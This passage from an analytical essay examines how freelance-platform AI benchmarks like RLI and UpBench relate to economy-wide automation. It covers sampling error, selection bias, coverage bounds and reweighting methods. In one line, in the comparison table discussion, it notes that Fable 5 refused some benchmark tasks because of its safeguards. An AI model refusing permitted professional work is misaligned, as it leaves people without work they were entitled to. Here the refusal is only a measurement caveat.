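Studies of employees have found very different effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analyzed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had seen no such decline. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

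The two results are compatible, since a large loss for the youngest workers can be hidden in an average over all ages, and Danish employers may have reacted differently. Employment predictions based on the early Upwork studies would have overestimated job losses among Danish workers in general and underestimated them among young Americans in exposed jobs.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) links freelancer use to AI use more directly, using payment data from a US expense-management company to track what firms spent on freelance marketplaces and AI providers. Firms that had relied most on freelancers before ChatGPT's release cut that spending and adopted AI sooner. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, these firms spent only about three cents more on AI.

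The apparent cost of replacing freelancers with AI, 3% of what the freelancers cost, excludes employees' time, such as an hour now spent correcting a machine translation. Firms may also have dropped some freelance projects without replacing them.

That employee also weakens the case for using freelance data as an early warning. When a company gives its brochures to an employee instead of a translator on Upwork, the employee may become slightly harder to lay off. Demand on the platform would then fall while demand for staff stayed stable or even rose. Freelance data would be a poor guide to how many people employers will need, even though it would be a good guide to which tasks AI has made cheaper.

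To test this, researchers could rank types of work by how far their Upwork posts fell in 2023, then check whether employment in the matching occupations fell in the same order over the next three years. They would do best to look at junior staff separately, because entry-level posts have fallen faster than the rest on Upwork and the decline in the American payroll data is among the youngest employees.

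## How large the error in a platform-based score can be

Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% on RLI could differ from the share of all paid work it can do for three reasons. Another 240 projects collected in the same way would have given a slightly different score, which is *sampling error*. The builders' methods may have favored projects that AI can do, or ones it can't, which is *selection within the frame*. And most work never reaches a platform, which is the problem of *coverage*. The total error is the sum of the three parts:

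score − *P* = (score − *E*) + (*E* − *F*) + (*F* − *P*)

*E* is the average score the model would get over many samples collected in the same way. *F* is the share of all platform projects it could do, and *P* is the share of work it could do in the target population. Someone who makes only the platform claim wants to know *F*, so the last part doesn't matter. (Grading mistakes would come on top of all this.)

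### The margin from having only 240 projects

If RLI's projects were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) ≈ 0.062

or about 6 percentage points either way, giving a range from 35% to 48%. The real margin is probably a little wider, because some freelancers sold two projects, and two projects by one person tend to be alike.

The public leaderboard from Scale Labs gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. According to the leaderboard, scores use only the 230 projects that RLI keeps private, but the percentages fit 240 better. Opus 4.8's 8.33% matches 20 out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The difference hardly affects the margin, which is 6.2 points with 240 projects and 6.4 with 230.

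Sampling error was a bigger problem for comparisons when scores were low. Manus's six successes in October 2025 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two, and that gap of four projects could easily be luck. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 48 projects, or 20 percentage points. The margin of error on that lead would be only about 10 points even in the noisiest possible case, where the two models succeeded at completely different projects.

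### Selection and the odds of success

Suppose a platform has 1,000 projects and AI can do 500 of them. A benchmark builder takes one in ten of the projects AI can do and two in ten of the rest. The sample then has 50 projects that AI can do and 100 that it can't, so the score is 33% instead of 50%.

This is easiest to describe using odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The true odds here are 500 to 500, or 1. The odds in the sample are 50 to 100, or ½. In general, if projects that AI can do are *r* times as likely to be included as other projects, then

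odds in the sample = *r* × true odds

Converting a score to odds, dividing by *r*, and converting back gives the corrected score. A score of 41.3% means odds of 0.70. If *r* is ½, the true odds are 1.41, or a rate of 58%. If *r* is 2, the true odds are 0.35, or a rate of 26%.

| Score | *r* = ¼ | *r* = ½ | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 41.3% | 74% | 58% | 26% | 15% |
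| 95% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 83% |

Selection bias shifts a middling score by many more percentage points than a very low or very high one. It could have shifted RLI scores only fairly slightly in 2025, but it can now shift them by about as much as it ever will.

Nobody has measured *r* for RLI. The benchmark leaves out writing, which lowers *r*, and requires a complete brief, which probably raises it. But values like ½ and 2 aren't extreme. GPT-5's odds of success in 2025 were 63 to 259 on UpBench and 4 to 236 on RLI, which differ by a factor of 14. Some of that difference comes from UpBench's more lenient grading. Even if selection accounted for only a factor of 4 and grading for the rest, at least one of the two benchmarks would have an *r* of at most ½ or at least 2.

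A benchmark's *r* also changes over time. In the earlier invented example, the writing that RLI excluded would have been 15% of the benchmark, and AI could do 90% of it throughout. Excluding it gives an *r* of about 0.14 when the score is 2.5%, but 0.74 when the score is 41.3%. The *r* rises because, in the example, writing made up most of what AI could do in 2025 but a much smaller part of it by late 2026.

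### Why more projects wouldn't fix it

The natural response to a doubtful sample is to collect a bigger one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that shows why this often fails. It holds for any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

For a benchmark, *ρ* is the correlation between whether a project is in the sample (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't) and whether AI can do it (1 if it can, 0 if it can't), calculated over every project on the platform. Meng calls this the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if the sample favors projects that AI can do, negative if it favors projects that AI can't do, and close to zero in a random sample.

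*f* is the share of all the projects that are in the sample. *σ* is the standard deviation of the second column, which is largest when AI can do half of the projects and zero when it can do all or none. The formula needs no statistical assumptions, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It does require the recorded results to be right, so it doesn't correct for a grader who passes bad work.

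Suppose the platform has a million projects, AI can do 58% of them, and *r* is ½, so that a sample of 240 gives 41%. Then *f* is 0.00024, the square root is about 65, and *σ* is 0.49. A *ρ* of only −0.005 is enough to produce the 17-point error. A correlation that weak would be hard to see on a scatter plot, but it produces a large error because it is multiplied by about 65.

By coincidence, Meng estimated almost the same correlation, about −0.005, for Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In the benchmark example, the 240 projects are about as informative as a random sample of eight.

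If the builders buy 2,400 projects instead, the square root falls from 65 to 20. But if they recruit freelancers with the same advertisement and apply the same filters, *r* is still ½. The correlation then grows by the same factor as the square root shrinks, so the error stays at 17 points. Only the textbook margin improves, from 6 points to 2. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). The builders would report a score of 41%, plus or minus 2, when the truth is 58%.

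Researchers can't calculate the correlation *ρ* from the sample alone, because every project in it has a 1 in the first column. They also need the true figure from another source. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) could calculate it because the Centers for Disease Control published figures for how many Americans had been vaccinated. The estimates from some very large surveys were well above those figures. There is no such figure for how many Upwork projects AI can do. Upwork could get a reasonable estimate by giving agents a few hundred completed jobs drawn at random from its own records. Some would be hard to grade, but we would probably still learn more about *F* from that small sample than from thousands of purchased projects.

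### Work that never reaches a platform

Let *c* be coverage, the share of the target population's work that is in the frame, and let *U* be the share of the uncovered work that AI can do. The true rate is an average of the covered and uncovered parts:

*P* = *c* × *F* + (1 − *c*) × *U*

Subtracting this from *F* gives the coverage error:

*F* − *P* = (1 − *c*) × (*F* − *U*)

The error in a platform-based score is the share of work the platform doesn't cover, multiplied by the difference in score between covered and uncovered work. In the restaurant example, the receipts missed four-fifths of meals. People ate chips at 30% of the covered meals and 5% of the uncovered ones, so the estimate from the receipts was too high by 0.8 × 25, or 20 percentage points.

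A platform benchmark contains no information about *U*, so one approach is to consider the best and worst values it could take. As a small example, when Fable 5's test was interrupted in July 2026, 22 of the 240 projects were missing. The model's score had to be between 14.6% if it failed them all, a figure given by 新智元, and 23.8% if it succeeded at them all. The score turned out to be 15.8%.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report bounds like these before they add any assumptions. For the whole economy, the bounds are very wide. Suppose, for illustration, that platform-like work made up 20% of all hours and AI could do 41.3% of it. AI could then do 8% of all work if it could do none of the other work (0.2 × 41.3), and 88% if it could do all of it. The distance between the bounds always equals the share of hours outside platform-like work, here 80 percentage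 points, however good the sample of platform work is.

Twenty percent is also a generous estimate of coverage, because it includes all work that resembles platform projects, even work that firms do themselves. Spending on Upwork is about 0.03% of US wages. If coverage were that low, the bounds would run from 0.01% to 99.98%.

Assumptions can narrow the bounds a lot. The table keeps the illustrative 20% and uses the finding that 37% of US jobs can be done from home. It treats the 37% as a share of hours and assumes that all platform-like work falls within it.

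| Assumption about the other 80% of hours | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 88% |
| It is no easier for AI than platform work | 8% | 41% |
| AI can do nothing in jobs that can't be done from home | 8% | 25% |
| The same, and AI's success rate on other remote work is within 20 points of its rate on platform work | 12% | 19% |
| AI does equally well on it | 41% | 41% |

People who quote 41% as the share of jobs that AI can do are relying on the assumption in the table's last row, usually without noticing. This assumption is the strongest in the table and the hardest to believe, because it implies that AI can do two-fifths of the work of plumbers and nurses.

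The most useful assumption is that AI can do none of the work in jobs that have to be done in person, because it removes most of the uncertainty and is close to true of software agents today. It isn't exactly true, since these jobs can include desk work, such as the menus and rotas a head chef writes. If AI could do a tenth of the hours in such jobs, the top of that range would rise from 25% to about 32%. The assumption may also become less accurate over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for the purpose.

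The assumption that work outside the platforms is no easier for AI than platform work may be wrong, because so much office work consists of messages and status reports.

If *r* could be anywhere from ½ to 2 and the sampling margin is 6 points, AI could do between 21% and 64% of platform projects. Most of that uncertainty comes from selection. For the whole economy, with 20% coverage and no assumptions about the rest, the range is 4% to 93%. Incomplete coverage alone gives 8% to 88%, so uncovered work matters far more than sample size for claims about the whole economy.

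### Rankings of models

So far this section has been about absolute scores, such as "AI can do 41% of platform projects". A biased sample can still rank two models correctly, because the better one will score higher if the bias is the same for both.

Fable 5.2's odds of success on RLI (99 to 141) are 2.6 times those of Opus 5.5 (51 to 189). If *r* is the same for both models, it cancels out of the odds formula, and the ratio would also be 2.6 across the whole platform. Epidemiologists rely on the same property when they study far more sick people than a random sample would contain. But *r* may differ between the models. It depends on what each model can do, as the writing example showed, and models are good at different things.

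Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra leads by seven projects on RLI, but RLI probably contains less software work than Upwork, so that small lead might well disappear in a sample that matched Upwork's mix of work.

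Comparisons with other tests of professional work give mixed results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on an earlier version of one such test, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks from many industries, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* includes newer models.

| Models compared | RLI | Agents' Last Exam |
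|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 15.8% and 6.3% | 22.8% and 23.8% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 21.3% and 20.8% | 43.4% and 42.6% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra perform almost equally on both tests, finishing one project apart on RLI and one task apart on the newer version of the exam. But RLI shows a very large gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 that the exam does not show. This second comparison is imperfect because Fable 5's 22.8% covers only the tasks it answered itself, as its safeguards made it refuse some, and because the software around the models differed.

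Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on RLI is far too big to be sampling error, but Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 stays slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, another test based on professional tasks. He points out that a judge assesses the finished work on GDPval-AA, but that can't fully explain the difference, because human judges assess the work on RLI too. It seems more likely that Fable 5.2's advantage is largest on difficult and complicated projects, and that RLI has more of them. Mowshowitz finds the two models about equally good for most everyday purposes and still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing.

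So a large gap between two models' RLI scores can support a claim that one is better than the other at projects like RLI's. Extending the ranking to other kinds of work requires evidence from that work.

### Trends over time

A trend is right only if the bias stays about the same from year to year. For example, the bias of the Center for AI Safety's AI judge changed, although that bias came from grading rather than selection. The judge matched human evaluators on older models but passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, when humans had passed 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but anyone relying on it would have thought that progress was several times faster than it was.

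RLI's own trend has similar problems, though probably milder ones. The projects stay the same, but the budgets and software have changed, and *r* probably has too. In the writing example, leaving out writing turned a threefold rise into a sixteenfold one. The distortion is much smaller in percentage points, with a rise of 39 points on RLI compared with 33 when writing is included. Claims like "the score rose sixteenfold" are therefore much less robust than claims about points.

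The share of platform projects that AI could do has almost certainly risen. Even if *r* had gone from ½ in October 2025 to 2 in November 2026, a large shift that would exaggerate progress, the true share would still have risen from about 5% to 26%.

It is harder to say whether other work has changed in the same way, because RLI measures only *F*. If coverage is fixed, the change in *P* is *c* times the change in *F*, plus (1 − *c*) times the change in *U*. Epoch AI has tried to measure a little of *U* using work from its own office. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every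 task would have been rejected or revised if a human had submitted it.

A score of 0 out of 11 on Epoch's tasks may not be much worse than Fable 5.1's 17.9% on RLI, because a model that could do 17.9% of Epoch's tasks would still fail all 11 about one time in nine. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing the tasks that AI can do sets *r* to zero, so the score will be 0% however much of the office's work AI can do. The removal made sense for Epoch, which now partly automates that step, but it means the score can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

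*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested these two models and four others in November, and that none met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it had more than doubled its predecessor's score on RLI. This is weak evidence against a shared trend across the two sets of tasks, since a model could improve a lot on Epoch's tasks and still miss the standard. But there is no sign yet that work inside firms is becoming automatable as quickly as RLI's projects are.

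### Would an AI that could do every project be able to do other work?

Mazeika and colleagues have a good answer to much of this. They contrast AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. Those people learned other jobs, which the calculator couldn't do because it could do only arithmetic. AI, they argue, has general skills. An AI that could do all current remote work, and hadn't merely been trained to pass the test, would probably have many of the general skills that people have, so it could learn new jobs as they appeared.

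If that is right, the coverage problem shrinks. Real models that excel at architecture, animation and data analysis can also write a memo, but the worst-case bounds include no assumption about how well a model does uncovered work. Fable 5.2's performance with robots supports the argument, because Anthropic says the model improved even at robotics tasks for which nobody had explicitly trained it, and robotics is very different from freelance work such as logo design.

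The argument is much stronger for a score near 100% than for one near 40%. To finish nearly all of RLI's projects, a model has to write code, edit sound, build 3D models, follow a client's sketch and notice its own mistakes, and excelling at one of these skills can't make up for lacking another. But a model can reach 41% with strengths in some skills making up for gaps in others. One model might get that score by finishing almost all of the coding and image projects and none of the video or audio, while another might finish about two-fifths of each kind. The two would be useful to very different employers.

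In RLI's results, AI success doesn't fall as projects take people longer. If difficulty for AI did rise steadily with project length, or with some other simple feature, a middling score would be easier to interpret. It would show how difficult a project the model could handle, and researchers could look for the same level of difficulty in office work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that even the newest model has uneven abilities. He thinks it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but still well behind them in important parts of many tasks.

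A very high score would also be less sensitive to selection, since even an *r* of 2 only reduces 95% to 90%. But the worst-case bounds for the economy would remain wide, at 20% to 100% for a perfect score with 20% coverage. The argument from general skills would have to close that gap, but Mazeika and colleagues base it on an AI that can do all remote work. They acknowledge that even a perfect score on RLI wouldn't establish that ability, because the benchmark leaves out most work with other people.

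A model that scored 95% on RLI would still fail 12 projects, and how much that mattered would depend on what those projects had in common. If they were scattered across every field, the failures might be no more worrying than a good employee's occasional mistakes. If all 12 required listening carefully to a recording, the model would lack a skill that matters in every job with meetings, yet this would lower its score by only five percentage points.

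## How to reweight platform samples to the economy

Researchers can reweight freelance projects the way pollsters reweight respondents. Pollsters who interview too many graduates give each graduate's answer less weight, so that graduates' share of the poll matches their share of the population. Similarly, if a benchmark has too much animation and too little bookkeeping compared with the economy, researchers can count each animation project for less and each bookkeeping project for more. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the weights is hard, and reweighting can't correct for kinds of work that the benchmark doesn't contain.

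### Projects, hours or dollars

Counting dollars instead of projects cuts Manus's 2025 score on RLI from 2.5% to 1.2%. It also moves GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4. GPT-5 completed four projects, which Mazeika and colleagues value at $1,180, while Grok 4 completed five, which they value at $858.

The right unit for weighting depends on the claim. A freelancer who wonders how many of next year's jobs could go to AI should count projects. Upwork's shareholders should count dollars, because the company's fees depend on what clients spend. Neither unit works for the whole economy, since most employees' work doesn't come in separate projects with separate prices. The remaining options are hours and pay. Hours measure how much human time AI could replace, while pay gives a lawyer's hour more weight than a receptionist's.

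If each RLI project were weighted by its own price, a few projects would dominate the score. The most expensive one cost $22,500, so an agent that completed only that project would score about 16% by value, compared with 0.4% by number of projects. Weighting by hours would be somewhat less lopsided, but Mazeika and colleagues have completion times for only 84% of the projects, compared with prices for 95%.

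A sensible compromise is to weight each kind of work by its share of hours or pay in the economy, and to weight projects equally within each kind. If bookkeepers earn 1% of all wages, the bookkeeping projects together get 1% of the weight, however many there are and whatever they cost. This assumes that AI does about as well on large bookkeeping projects as on small ones.

### Matching Upwork's categories to occupations

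Official statistics report employment and pay by occupation, so researchers need a crosswalk that matches each of Upwork's categories with one or more occupations. Translation is easy to match, but a product animation could be the work of an animator, an industrial designer or a film editor, and official lists have no heading like Upwork's "NFT, AR/VR & Game Art". When a project fits several occupations, researchers can split its weight among them. Ideally, two people would make the matches separately, because their disagreements would give some idea of how much the final figure depends on judgment.

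Mazeika and colleagues preferred Upwork's list to O\*NET partly because O\*NET's most detailed work activities include items as generic as "Read materials to determine needed actions", so a benchmark could cover many activities without covering many kinds of work. They also object that O\*NET's occupations describe the broad, continuing responsibilities of long-term workers, which don't match self-contained projects.

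These are good reasons not to measure RLI's breadth by checking off O\*NET activities. They matter less for weighting, which only requires judging who would do a project if an employer kept it in-house. O\*NET also lists tasks for each occupation, which are much more specific than the generic activities. UpBench's database has a field linking each job to such tasks, so Yi and colleagues evidently thought the match was feasible.

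One reason to use O\*NET is that jobs include continuing responsibilities, which freelance projects may omit. If half of a bookkeeper's duties match no project in the benchmark, comparing the benchmark with O\*NET's task list will reveal the gap.

It is harder to decide how much of an occupation a few projects can represent. UpBench's administrative jobs are mostly data entry and transcription. They could represent only America's data-entry clerks or all its office staff, a group roughly a hundred times as large that includes receptionists and payroll clerks.

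### Post-stratification

In *post-stratification*, the simplest of the weighting methods, researchers divide the sample into groups, find AI's success rate in each group, and average the rates according to each group's share of the target population:

reweighted score = Σ *W* × *p*

The reweighted score is Σ*Wp*, where *W* is a group's share of the target population, *p* is AI's success rate in that group, and the sum is over all groups. Suppose a benchmark has 80 design projects, of which AI completes 40, and 20 administrative projects, of which it completes 2. Its score is 42%. If design makes up 10% of the hours in the target population and administration 90%, the reweighted score is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%, or 14%.

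*Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* (Wu, 2022) lists conditions under which reweighting works for surveys of people. The groups have to capture whatever affects how likely someone is to take part. Within each group, participation has to be fairly random, with no one deliberately excluded. The population shares have to come from a reliable outside source, and people who never answer surveys have to resemble those who do.

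Official statistics can supply the shares, but the other conditions are hard for a platform benchmark to meet. For example, the bookkeeping that firms would never post on Upwork would have to be about as hard for AI as the bookkeeping they do post.

### GPT-5's UpBench score with different weights

UpBench is convenient for a worked example because it gives success rates for eight categories of work. However, these rates don't quite match the overall results. They imply totals of 21% for GPT-5, 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4, while the reported totals are 19.6%, 19.9% and 39.8%. (This calculation uses 19 software jobs and 33 administrative ones, the counts that best fit the rates and the total of 322 jobs.) The two sets may come from different versions of the data, since Yi and colleagues mention an earlier release. The example uses GPT-5's figures because they match most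 closely, but the results could easily be off by a couple of points.

The table has two sets of weights, in millions of US workers. The broad crosswalk matches each category with a whole family of occupations, so administration stands for all office staff. The narrow crosswalk mostly keeps to occupations that do the kind of work in UpBench, such as data-entry clerks and software developers. The weights are illustrative round numbers that are about the right size but aren't official counts.

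| Category | UpBench jobs | GPT-5's success rate | Broad weight | Narrow weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 | 53% | 5 | 2 |
| Data science | 14 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 30% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 21% | 10 | 3 |
| Writing | 43 | 14% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Translation | 12 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 7% | 13 | 1 |
| Administration | 33 | 6% | 18.5 | 0.2 |

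GPT-5 scores 21% unweighted, 16% with the broad weights and 29% with the narrow ones. Switching from the broad crosswalk to the narrow one nearly doubles the score, a much bigger effect than the sampling error in the unweighted score, which is about 4 points either way. If workers in the first four categories earn twice as much as the others, weighting by pay instead of headcount raises the broad score from 16% to 20%.

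These figures don't measure the share of American work that GPT-5 could do. Even the broad weights cover only about 50 million workers, less than a third of US employment. More than a third of that weight comes from 33 administrative jobs, of which GPT-5 completed two. Upwork also deliberately chose simple jobs in every category, and giving a simple engineering job more weight doesn't make it more representative of engineering.

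The example is still useful for judging how much the mix of work could matter. With these success rates, any set of weights would give GPT-5 a score between 6% and 53%, the rates in its worst and best categories.

### Raking

Researchers may want to match a sample to the target population on several traits at once, such as occupation and size of employer. Post-stratification then requires the population share of every combination, such as bookkeepers at small firms. Statistics offices often publish only separate totals for occupations and for firm sizes. In that case researchers can use *raking*, which needs only those totals.

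Suppose a benchmark has 60 software projects and 40 administrative ones, with 10 of each done for large clients. In the target population, administration makes up 80% of the work and large employers account for 60%. The researchers first scale the weights so that administration has 80% of the total. Large clients now have only 23% of the weight, so the researchers scale those projects up to 60%. This reduces software's share from 20% to 17%, so they repeat both steps until the weights stop changing.

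Raking needs less data than post-stratification but makes a stronger assumption. Elliott and Valliant (2017) explain in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* that post-stratification allows every combination of traits to have its own average, while raking assumes that each trait has the same effect whatever the others are. For example, administrative work might be harder for AI at large employers, because it involves their internal systems, while employer size makes no difference to programming. Raking could then give the wrong score even if the weighted sample exactly matched the economy's totals for both type of work and employer size.

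### Inverse-probability weights

Researchers can also estimate each project's inclusion probability and weight the project by its inverse. If a café's logo had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in the benchmark and a company's budget forecast had a one-in-a-million chance, the forecast should count a thousand times as much. The score is then

Σ (*y* / *π*) / Σ (1 / *π*)

where *π* is a project's inclusion probability and *y* is 1 if AI completed it and 0 if it didn't.

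For volunteer web surveys, Elliott and Valliant break the probability into steps. A person has to have internet access, join the panel, get picked for the survey and respond. A piece of work has its own steps to pass before it can enter a benchmark:

*π* = P(remote) × P(outsourced, if remote) × P(on a platform, if outsourced) × P(in the benchmark, if on a platform)

The benchmark can't supply these probabilities by itself, because it contains only work that made it through every step. Researchers also need a *reference sample*, a random sample of the target population that records the same traits. They could ask randomly chosen workers to describe a task they did last week, including whether they had written instructions and how many colleagues were involved. No AI would need to attempt these tasks, so this would cost far less than building a second benchmark.

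*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) shows how to estimate the probabilities from the two samples. The main version chooses them so that a sample drawn with those probabilities from the population the reference sample represents would be expected to have the same trait totals as the actual benchmark sample. If office staff do most of the work in the population but appear in few benchmark projects, office work gets a low probability and therefore a high weight.

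Chen and colleagues show that simply pooling the two samples and predicting which one each item came from gives biased results. The share of office work in the pooled sample reflects the items researchers happened to collect, not how common office work is in the population.

The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that, among pieces of work with the same recorded traits, those AI can do are as likely to enter the benchmark as those it can't. The second, called *overlap*, is that every piece of work has some chance of entering.

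The first assumption fails if a freelancer sells only a project with unusually tidy files and the researchers don't record how tidy the files are. It also fails if the researchers ignore project categories, because RLI excluded content writing for being too easy for AI. If they do record categories, the overlap condition fails instead, because writing projects had no chance of entering the sample.

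### Small groups and the Xbox poll

If researchers divide 240 projects by occupation, client size and type of output, many groups will have one project or none. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* makes small groups more stable by pulling their success rates towards the overall average. In a simple version,

group estimate = *k* × group's own rate + (1 − *k*) × overall rate

*k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*² / *n*)

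Here *n* is the number of projects in the group, *σ*² measures how much results vary within a group, and *τ*² measures how much the true rates vary between groups. The more projects a group has, the closer *k* is to 1 and the less its rate is adjusted.

For GPT-5 on UpBench, *σ*² is about 0.17. If categories typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, *τ*² is 0.0225. Translation has only 12 jobs, so *k* is 0.62 and its estimate rises from 8% to 13%. Engineering has 91 jobs, so its estimate barely changes, from 30% to 29%. Researchers then weight these estimates by population shares, as in ordinary post-stratification. Full versions use several traits in the regression, so each group's estimate also draws on data from similar groups.

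Elliott and Valliant describe one use of this method. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers polled nearly 350,000 Xbox users. The respondents were mostly white and male, and the raw results were severely biased towards Mitt Romney. After adjustment, the estimates agreed well with conventional polls and the election result.

That sample was big enough to include useful numbers of people from groups that rarely use an Xbox, such as older women from ethnic minorities. The researchers also knew each person's party and 2008 vote, which predict votes very well. RLI has only 240 projects, and no known trait predicts AI success on a project nearly as well as party predicts a vote. The method assumes that people or projects in the same group are alike, whether or not they are in the sample. That assumption is therefore much less safe for RLI than it was for the Xbox poll.

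### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust* estimation combines two models. One predicts a project's chance of entering the benchmark, and the other predicts whether AI can complete it. Like inverse-probability weighting, it needs a benchmark and a reference sample with the same recorded traits. The estimate is

average prediction in the reference sample + weighted average of (actual result − prediction) in the benchmark

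Suppose the second model predicts that AI could do 30% of the tasks in the reference sample. In the benchmark, after inverse-probability weighting, AI completed 40% of the projects, but the model predicted 35%. The model's benchmark prediction was 5 points too low, so we add 5 points to the 30% and get a final estimate of 35%.

The estimate will be close to the truth in large samples if at least one of the two models is right. Both still depend on the overlap condition and on recorded traits that explain the selection.

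Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated populations of 20,000, with four traits that affected both selection and the outcome. When they left one trait out of one model, the method that relied on that model alone failed, while the doubly robust estimate stayed accurate. They didn't test leaving the same trait out of both models, which is the case to worry about for AI benchmarks. If nobody has recorded how much unwritten knowledge a task requires, neither model can include it.

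### How many projects are left?

All of these methods make some projects count for more than others, so the score depends heavily on fewer of them. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, called the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

where *w* is each project's weight. If all 240 projects have the same weight, the effective size is 240.

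Suppose 24 of RLI's projects resemble office work and office work makes up 70% of the target population. Those 24 projects would get 70% of the weight and the other 216 would share the rest. The effective sample size would fall from 240 to 48. With a score of 41.3%, the margin of error would grow from about 6 percentage points to 14.

Weighting each project by its own price would be worse. Mazeika and colleagues report that prices are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. For such weights, the effective size is the number of projects multiplied by (median / mean)². With a median of $200 and a mean of $633, the 228 or so projects with known prices have an effective size of only about 23 equally weighted ones. The $22,500 project accounts for much of this reduction. Even if all the others had cost the same, the effective size would be just 36.

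Kish's formula is an approximation and measures only the loss of precision. A score with a margin of error of 14 points can be better than one with a margin of 6 if the weights removed a bias of 20 points. Researchers can also cap the largest weights, which makes the score more stable but restores some of the bias.

### Work with no chance of inclusion

None of the 23 categories in RLI's final list falls under customer service, IT and networking, sales and marketing, or writing, which are four of Upwork's 12 main groups of work. Researchers can't correct for this by reweighting, because RLI has no projects in those groups to give more weight.

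Wu distinguishes between missing people who had some chance of being sampled and missing people who had none. A survey that recruits at shopping centers misses everyone who stays home that week, but they had some chance of being there, so this may do little harm if the shoppers are close to a random sample of the city. Similarly, RLI's builders missed freelancers who happened not to see their advertisement. But if a survey requires internet access and a fifth of the population has none, those people have no chance of taking part. Customer service is missing from RLI in this second way, because the builders excluded it by rule. Wu says there is "no simple fix" for this second kind of omission.

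Researchers can still produce a score when some groups have no projects, so the gap is easy to overlook. They can drop the missing groups and rescale the remaining weights, but the score then describes a smaller population. They can merge customer service with data entry, but this assumes that AI is equally good at both. A multilevel model will also give an estimate for a missing group, based on the overall average or on groups that look similar.

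The broad weights for UpBench have the same flaw. About half of the 13 million sales workers are cashiers and shop assistants, while most of UpBench's sales and marketing jobs involve finding potential customers for a business. The weights therefore apply GPT-5's 7% success rate on those jobs to running a cash register, which a software agent can't do.

Researchers would do better to report a reweighted score only for work that resembles something in the sample, and to state what share of the target population that work makes up. For the rest, they could give worst-case bounds or collect new data.

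### Why project length is a poor trait to weight on

Weighting can fail even when the sample includes every group. Elliott and Valliant discuss the polls before Britain's 2015 election. The polls used quotas and weights for traits such as age, sex, region and social grade, but they were still wrong, and an inquiry blamed unrepresentative samples. Elliott and Valliant also cite a review of 19 studies that gave the same questionnaire to online volunteers and, through interviewers, to random samples. Only one study found consistently equivalent answers, and weighting generally didn't reduce the differences by much.

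Weighting by a trait can correct a benchmark score only if the trait is related both to a project's chance of inclusion and to AI's chance of success. Project length looks like a good candidate, because many office tasks take minutes while RLI's projects typically took a person many hours, and longer projects seem likely to be harder for AI.

Weighting RLI projects to match the length of office tasks would hardly change the benchmark's automation rate, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. If AI completes the same share of short and long projects, every mixture of the two gives the same score. The weighting would also reduce the effective sample size, and it could mislead readers into thinking that RLI now resembled office work. Weighting by price would probably not be much better, since price is closely related to length (the correlation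 between their logarithms is 0.785).

Length may still be useful within software, where the Center says longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. But the flat pattern gives some support to counting projects equally within each kind of work, as in the compromise described earlier. If large and small projects have similar success rates, giving large ones more weight makes little difference.

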